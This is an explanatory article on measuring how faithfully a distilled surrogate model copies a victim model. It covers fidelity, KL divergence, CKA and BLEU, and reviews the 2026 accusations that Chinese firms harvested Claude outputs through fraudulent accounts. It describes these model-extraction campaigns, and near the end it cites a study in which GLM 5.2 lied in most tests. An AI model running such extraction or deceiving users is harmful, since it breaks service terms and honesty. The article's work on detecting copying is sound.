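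| Starting weights | Fidelity | KL (nats) | CKA, early layers | CKA, middle | CKA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2% | 0.836 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Same as victim's | 77.1% | 0.838 | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.890 |

Sharing the starting weights raised CKA slightly at every depth but didn't improve fidelity or KL. The increases were smaller than the typical variation between the ten runs, so they may be due to chance. CKA was around 0.9 even for surrogates that disagreed with the victim on almost a quarter of the images. CKA needs a control as much as fidelity does, because two networks trained separately on the same task may also score high.

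### When similar behaviour does suggest similar mechanisms

The construction with vanishing KL proves that dissimilar representations are possible, but trained networks aren't a random sample of all the networks that fit the data. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks tended to have more similar outputs and representations on a simple task with two-dimensional inputs. They measured closeness with a measure related to logit distance rather than KL. In the 2026 paper, they acknowledge that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in models trained with cross-entropy, which their theorem about KL doesn't explain. They suggest that the early phase of training may push networks towards similar solutions.

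The answer may also depend on how similarity is measured. They cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues, in which models showed only limited similarity on linear measures but more when compared by nearest neighbours. Models are similar in this second sense if the inputs closest to a given input in one model are also closest to it in the other. Two representations can share many of these neighbourhoods without being related by a linear transformation.

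*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends near-identifiability to the internal representations in earlier layers, on the further condition that the layers after them neither stretch nor shrink small distances too much. If later layers map two very different internal states to almost the same output, an observer can't tell from the output which one occurred.

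Shared errors are also evidence that two models use similar methods, because many methods can produce a correct answer but a particular mistake often points to one of them. If two classifiers call a husky a wolf only when there is snow in the picture, both probably rely on the snow. Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency partly to find out whether two systems use similar strategies.

This argument is weaker for a surrogate and its victim than for models trained separately, because training rewards the surrogate for reproducing the victim's mistakes by any means. If the victim calls huskies wolves when there is snow in the picture, the surrogate might learn to make the same mistake by relying on the picture's pale colours. The two models would then share errors on ordinary test photos but disagree about a husky on pale sand. Testing them on pictures altered to separate the possible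 cues is therefore more informative than counting more errors of the same kind.

Someone with full access to both models, such as a company compressing its own network, can measure their representations directly. The bird experiment suggests training the same kind of linear classifier on each model's representations and checking whether it finds the concepts that matter. An outsider who can only query the victim can't do this, but if the service returns all the probabilities, the logit distance is the better guide to the last layer.

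## Applying the measures to language models that write text

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. Each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, so fidelity and KL-divergence apply to it directly. But users care about whole answers, which take hundreds of steps, and a negligible difference between the surrogate and the victim at each step can become very large over a whole answer.

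### What an evaluator can compare

| What the evaluator compares | Fidelity | KL-divergence | Access to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices on multiple-choice questions | share of questions with the same option | gap between the options' probabilities | text for fidelity, option probabilities for KL |
| Next-token predictions on a fixed text | share of positions with the same top token | mean gap per position | predictions at every position of a text the evaluator supplies |
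| Whole responses | share with the same wording, or the same final answer | gap between the probabilities of entire responses | text for fidelity, token probabilities for KL |

A language model answering multiple-choice questions can be treated as an ordinary classifier, so the methods in the earlier sections still apply, including CAPA and control models. To get a distribution over the options, evaluators usually take the probabilities of the tokens "A" to "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. This discards the probability of every other way to start the answer. If a model starts with "The answer is" 95% of the time, it starts with one of the four letters at most 5% of the time, and the rescaled probabilities describe only those rare cases.

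Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying when questions ask for a number, because a long calculation can produce many more wrong answers than the three available in a four-option question. If errors are independent, two wrong models will almost never give the same wrong number, so the expected agreement is close to ab, the chance that both are right. Common mistakes, such as copying the wrong figure from the question, raise the expected agreement somewhat.

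A fixed text yields far more data, because a single page has hundreds of token positions. Those positions aren't independent, so the margin of error depends more on the number of texts than on the number of tokens. The two models need the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "unbelievable" as one token and the other splits it into three, the models' next-token probabilities refer to different choices. Some services return probabilities only for tokens that their own model has written, so an outsider can't compare those models on a fixed text.

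### Small gaps add up

Suppose a surrogate and its victim pick the same token 90% of the time, independently at each position. The chance that they write the same 100 tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. On average, they write nine identical tokens before the first difference. They would need to pick the same token 99.3% of the time to have an even chance of writing 100 identical tokens.

Agreement is uneven across real texts, which can greatly change how often whole responses match, even when the average agreement per token is the same. If the models agree on 99% of tokens in half of the texts and on 81% in the other half, the average is still 90%, but they match in full on about 18% of the texts.

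KL-divergence adds up in a more orderly way. The probability of a response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging over the victim's responses gives the chain rule:

KL(response) = Σₜ average of KL(p(· | y_<t) ‖ q(· | y_<t))

Here y_<t means all tokens before position t, and p and q are the victim's and surrogate's next-token probabilities. If the KL-divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, it adds up to 25 nats over a 500-token response.

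By the earlier calculation, an observer who can compute both models' probabilities reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 3 nats. At this rate, that takes 60 tokens, or two or three sentences. After 500 tokens, the average log odds correspond to odds of about 70 billion to 1.

The next table applies this to values given earlier, assuming that each average holds throughout the victim's own responses. This is a strong assumption for the first row, because Wu and Xu measured only the first token of each answer.

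| Model compared with the original | KL per token (nats) | KL over 500 tokens | Tokens needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.010 | 5 | 300 |
| Gemma-3-4B with some weights deleted | 0.10 | 50 | 30 |
| Qwen3 surrogate, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 215 | 7 |
| Qwen3 surrogate, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.83 | 415 | 4 |

Matching the victim's exact wording is far too strict a test for most purposes, because even the victim itself, with its weights slightly rounded, would usually produce different wording within a page. If rounding changed the top token independently at each position, at the 4.4% rate Wu and Xu found, the rounded model would reproduce a 100-token response only about 1% of the time.

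The total KL over a response grows with its length even if the quality of the copy stays the same. A surrogate that averages 0.05 nats per token has a total of 25 nats over 500 tokens. An evaluator should therefore report KL per token along with the typical length of a response.

### Whose text comes before the next token

The chain rule requires the preceding tokens to come from the victim. In use, however, a surrogate predicts each token from text it has already written, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

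In an example from *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Randy has 37 blocks and uses 33 for a tower and 13 for a house, and the models must work out how many more blocks went into the tower. The victim subtracts 13 from 33 and gets 20. The surrogate subtracts 13 from 37 instead and gets 24, which is correct arithmetic on the wrong number. If an evaluator gave the surrogate the victim's text up to "33 − 13 =", it might well continue with 20. The comparison on the victim's text would then record one mismatch among dozens of tokens, although the surrogate's own answer is wrong.

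Training methods differ in the same respect. The study tested three of them on language models:

- Sequence-level distillation trains the surrogate to reproduce complete responses by the victim.
- Reverse-KL distillation minimises the divergence from surrogate to victim.
- Generalized distillation also lets the surrogate write some of the training texts itself and trains it on the victim's probabilities for those texts. By default, the study gave these texts half the weight.

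The last method gives the surrogate practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

An evaluator can measure KL on both the victim's responses and the surrogate's. Suppose it is 0.02 nats per token on the victim's responses and 0.30 on the surrogate's. The surrogate then imitates the victim well when continuing the victim's text, but less well when continuing its own. The second measurement requires the victim to score text it didn't write, which many services don't allow. The evaluator can also use human-written text, which is convenient and easy to share between research groups, but the result may differ from both of the others.

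### Estimating KL from responses

Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible response. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are already 2.5 billion possible two-token openings. The evaluator has to estimate the total from a sample of M responses by the victim:

Estimate = (1/M) Σₘ ln(p(yₘ) / q(yₘ))

Estimating KL-divergence from written text requires only the probability that each model gave to the tokens in that text. As with single answers, the estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative.

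*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise with a classical technique called Rao-Blackwellization. The evaluator still samples responses from the victim, but computes the exact KL between the victim's and surrogate's next-token distributions at each position and adds up the results. This replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with its average over all the tokens the victim could have generated. The expected total stays the same, and the variance never increases.

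If every step of a 500-token response had the probabilities from the earlier three-class example (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the victim, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the surrogate), the true total KL-divergence would be 13.4 nats. The simple estimate from one response would have a standard deviation of 4.9 nats, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the total would take about 14 responses. The step-by-step method would give 13.4 from the first response. With real text, the step-by-step estimate still varies somewhat between responses, because the gap between the models depends on what the victim has written so far.

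The better method requires every token's probability at every step. If the interface returns only the top few, the evaluator can pool the rest into one class at each step, as described earlier, and add up the KL-divergences from all the steps. The total is an estimate of a lower bound on the true KL.

When the victim returns only text, the evaluator can still compute the surrogate's cross-entropy on the victim's responses, which is the average of −ln q per token. This equals the KL plus the victim's entropy, which is unknown, so the evaluator can't calculate the KL itself. But the entropy cancels out when two models score the same responses, so the difference between their cross-entropies is the difference between their KLs. If a surrogate averages 0.90 nats per token and a control model averages 1.25, the surrogate's KL is 0.35 nats per token lower.

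This works only if the service samples its responses from the distribution of interest. At a temperature of 0, the victim's responses no longer reflect its probabilities. If the models have different tokenizers, the evaluator should compare the total for each response instead of the average per token.

### Same answer, different words

If one model writes "The capital is Paris" and the other writes "Paris is the capital", the two responses have no word in the same position. For factual questions, evaluators can extract the final answer from each response and compare only that. Fidelity then has its usual meaning, but it ignores the explanation, which may be what the user wants.

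Text-overlap scores try to measure the rest. One of the best known is BLEU, developed for machine translation, which counts how many short word sequences two texts have in common. A score of 1 means that they are identical. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* uses BLEU between the surrogate's and victim's written solutions as its measure of "reasoning fidelity", and reports the agreement of final answers separately. It gives three examples of school mathematics problems:

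| Problem | Victim's answer | Surrogate's answer | BLEU fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in a tower and a house | 20 | 24 | 0.77 |
| Pieces of gum in 28 packs of 4 | 112 | 56 | 0.79 |
| Students who suggested bacon | 125 | 125 | 0.13 |

The two wrong answers have high scores and the right one has a very low score. The study defends the high scores because the surrogate followed nearly the same steps as the victim and made one mistake, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare methods. The low score is harder to defend because both models did the same subtraction. The surrogate subtracted 185 from 310 directly, while the victim first wrote 185 + x = 310 and solved for x, so BLEU mostly measured the difference in wording.

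The researchers also tried sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a vector, and measured the angle between two texts' vectors. The rank correlation between this measure and BLEU was 0.97, so they reported only BLEU. The high correlation suggests that the embeddings added little information to BLEU in these data.

### Does a closer copy gain more from distillation?

The same study used Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion. It tested them on 19 tasks: six in mathematics, eight in common-sense reasoning and five in following instructions. Each surrogate had a control, the same small model fine-tuned without a victim. The table shows how often final answers matched the victim's. The last column is calculated from the others.

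| Surrogate and victim | Task | Control | Distilled | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 71.4% | 81.8% | 36% |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | MultiArith (several steps) | 73.7% | 84.7% | 42% |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | ARC-c (science, multiple choice) | 50.9% | 54.4% | 7% |
| Llama 1B and 8B | MultiArith | 62.5% | 71.5% | 24% |
| Llama 1B and 8B | GSM8K (harder word problems) | 12.7% | 14.0% | 2% |

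The low figures on GSM8K come mainly from weak models. The Llama control solved only 12.4% of the problems, and two models rarely give the same numerical answer unless both are right.

Text overlap can be much higher than agreement on answers. On GSM8K, the small Qwen surrogate had a BLEU fidelity of 51% but gave the same final answer as the victim on only 35% of problems. Distillation still changed the surrogate considerably. It agreed with its control, the same small model trained without a victim, on only 21% of problems, so its answers were closer to the victim's than to the control's.

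The "paradox" in the title is the weak link between fidelity and performance. The rank correlations between BLEU fidelity and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.30 across eleven tasks, and none was statistically significant. When fidelity was measured as agreement on final answers in mathematics, four of the six correlations were not statistically significant. The other two were negative, at −0.63 on MultiArith and −0.37 on SVAMP, a set of slightly altered word problems.

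The variable labelled "student performance" in the tables is probably the improvement from distillation, which is how the text describes it for two similar tables. Otherwise, the negative correlation for MultiArith would be very strange. The victims there were 93% to 97% accurate, so a surrogate's agreement with its victim can differ from the surrogate's accuracy by at most about seven percentage points. The surrogates' accuracies ranged from 73% to 98%, so a more accurate surrogate almost has to agree more often. A negative correlation with improvement makes sense, because small models agree least with their victims and have the most room to improve. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen model's average mathematics score by as much as 10.4 points, but the 7-billion-parameter model's by only 0.2.

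So the study shows that fidelity is a poor guide to how much a surrogate gained from its victim, not that fidelity and accuracy are unrelated. In another experiment that supports this, the team added random noise to the victim's logits before training. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 considerably distorted the probabilities that one surrogate learned from, but its mathematics score only fell from 65.1% to 59.3%. With a standard deviation of 5, a smaller surrogate's score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

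### Style and ability

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style more than its ability. Human raters liked the imitations, but they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Later work has found larger gains in ability, at least on tasks like those in the training data. The Qwen and Llama surrogates solved more mathematics problems, which style alone can't explain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and its report gives no figures. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard, distillation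 helps preserve selected skills in a smaller system but can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities.

A surrogate can also learn from a victim without acquiring its style. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* describes habits that could identify a victim. In a sample of 200 responses, Llama-3.3-70B used numbered "Step" headings in every response, about seven times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step in 33% of its responses. But a customised prompt can remove such habits from the victim's responses before anyone trains on them, so a suspect model that lacks them may still have learned from that victim. The lack of these habits is only weak evidence that it learned from a different model.

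Style can still be very distinctive. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They showed each text to other language models and asked which company's model had written it, without offering a list of candidates. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

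They did much worse on the other eight companies. All three wrongly named Claude as the source of at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Yet Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6.

A detector that doesn't recognise a model may name a familiar company, so this possibility has to be ruled out before a wrong attribution can count as evidence of copying. Fable 5.2 could hardly have learned to recognise K3's writing, because Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, after Fable's knowledge cutoff in June. Desai and colleagues think such guesses explain most cases in which the detectors wrongly attributed texts by openly available models to Claude, because the detectors' explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits.

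K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted Claude's dry wit in their texts, and individual detectors also noted Claude's way of ending a piece or its spaced dashes. They found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift, even after the team removed the dense style that recent models share. The result is consistent with training on Claude's text, but it measures resemblance in style, not how often K3 gives the same answer as Claude to a question.

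### The distillation accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other firms. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, and Google cited one with 100,000 queries.

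In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot.

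Neither of Anthropic's two reports compares the accused companies' models with Claude. Account records can show that someone collected material for training, and how much, but not how closely the resulting model resembles Claude, because that also depends on what the company did with the material.

The models' outputs became part of the dispute over Kimi K3. Soon after the model's release on 16 July, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he cited information held by the US government. Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns aimed mainly at its Opus models.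 It attributes the attempt on Fable to Zhipu, which gave up.

Much of the early public evidence concerned what K3 called itself. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That is a single trait, and a model can learn it from Claude conversations posted on the web.

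In a study covered by SoylentNews, Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim tested whether telling a model it was Claude changed its behaviour. GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on subjects sensitive in China, and to 85% when told it was Claude. In another test, the same instruction reduced how often it lied from 63–69% to 22%. The name made little difference to K3, which stopped calling itself Claude unprompted after 20 July. Berczi and Kim concluded that the models had absorbed Claude's picture of itself, but said that this didn't prove distillation.

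The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes the closest thing to a fidelity measurement, a 90-question experiment by researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk. The team gave several openly available models the first few words of a closed model's reasoning and compared how they continued. Starting the continuations from the same words avoids some of the drift between two separately written texts.

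For certain prompts, K3's continuations closely resembled the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The American model Inkling and a DeepSeek model didn't resemble Claude in this way, so they serve as rough controls. But Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of collecting Claude's reasoning too, so either the tested model hadn't learned from that material or the test couldn't detect that it had. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

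It is safer to repeat such tests on a downloaded copy of the suspect model, because a hosted service could return another model's replies. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. If so, an evaluator who used Moonshot's service at that time could have been comparing Claude with itself.

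An evaluator who has the weights can run a more direct test, using the cross-entropy method described above. The evaluator would measure how well K3 and K2.6 each predict a set of responses from Claude and a set from GPT. Suppose K3 improves on K2.6 by 0.10 nats per token on GPT's text and by 0.25 on Claude's. A generally better model should predict both kinds of text better, so the additional 0.15 nats would suggest that K3 had become more like Claude in particular.

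Even then, the result wouldn't show how Moonshot got the text. Claude's writing is common on the web, and companies can buy it. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts bought from data vendors.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies alleged that the companies used sophisticated systems to spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, lists the six companies named as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). The newspaper wrote that the advisory provided no evidence.

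China's foreign ministry called the claims in the US distillation advisory unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026). According to Global Times, the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators had also defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to The Standard.

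The Chinese embassy in Washington called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The six companies didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Finance.ua's *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей*.
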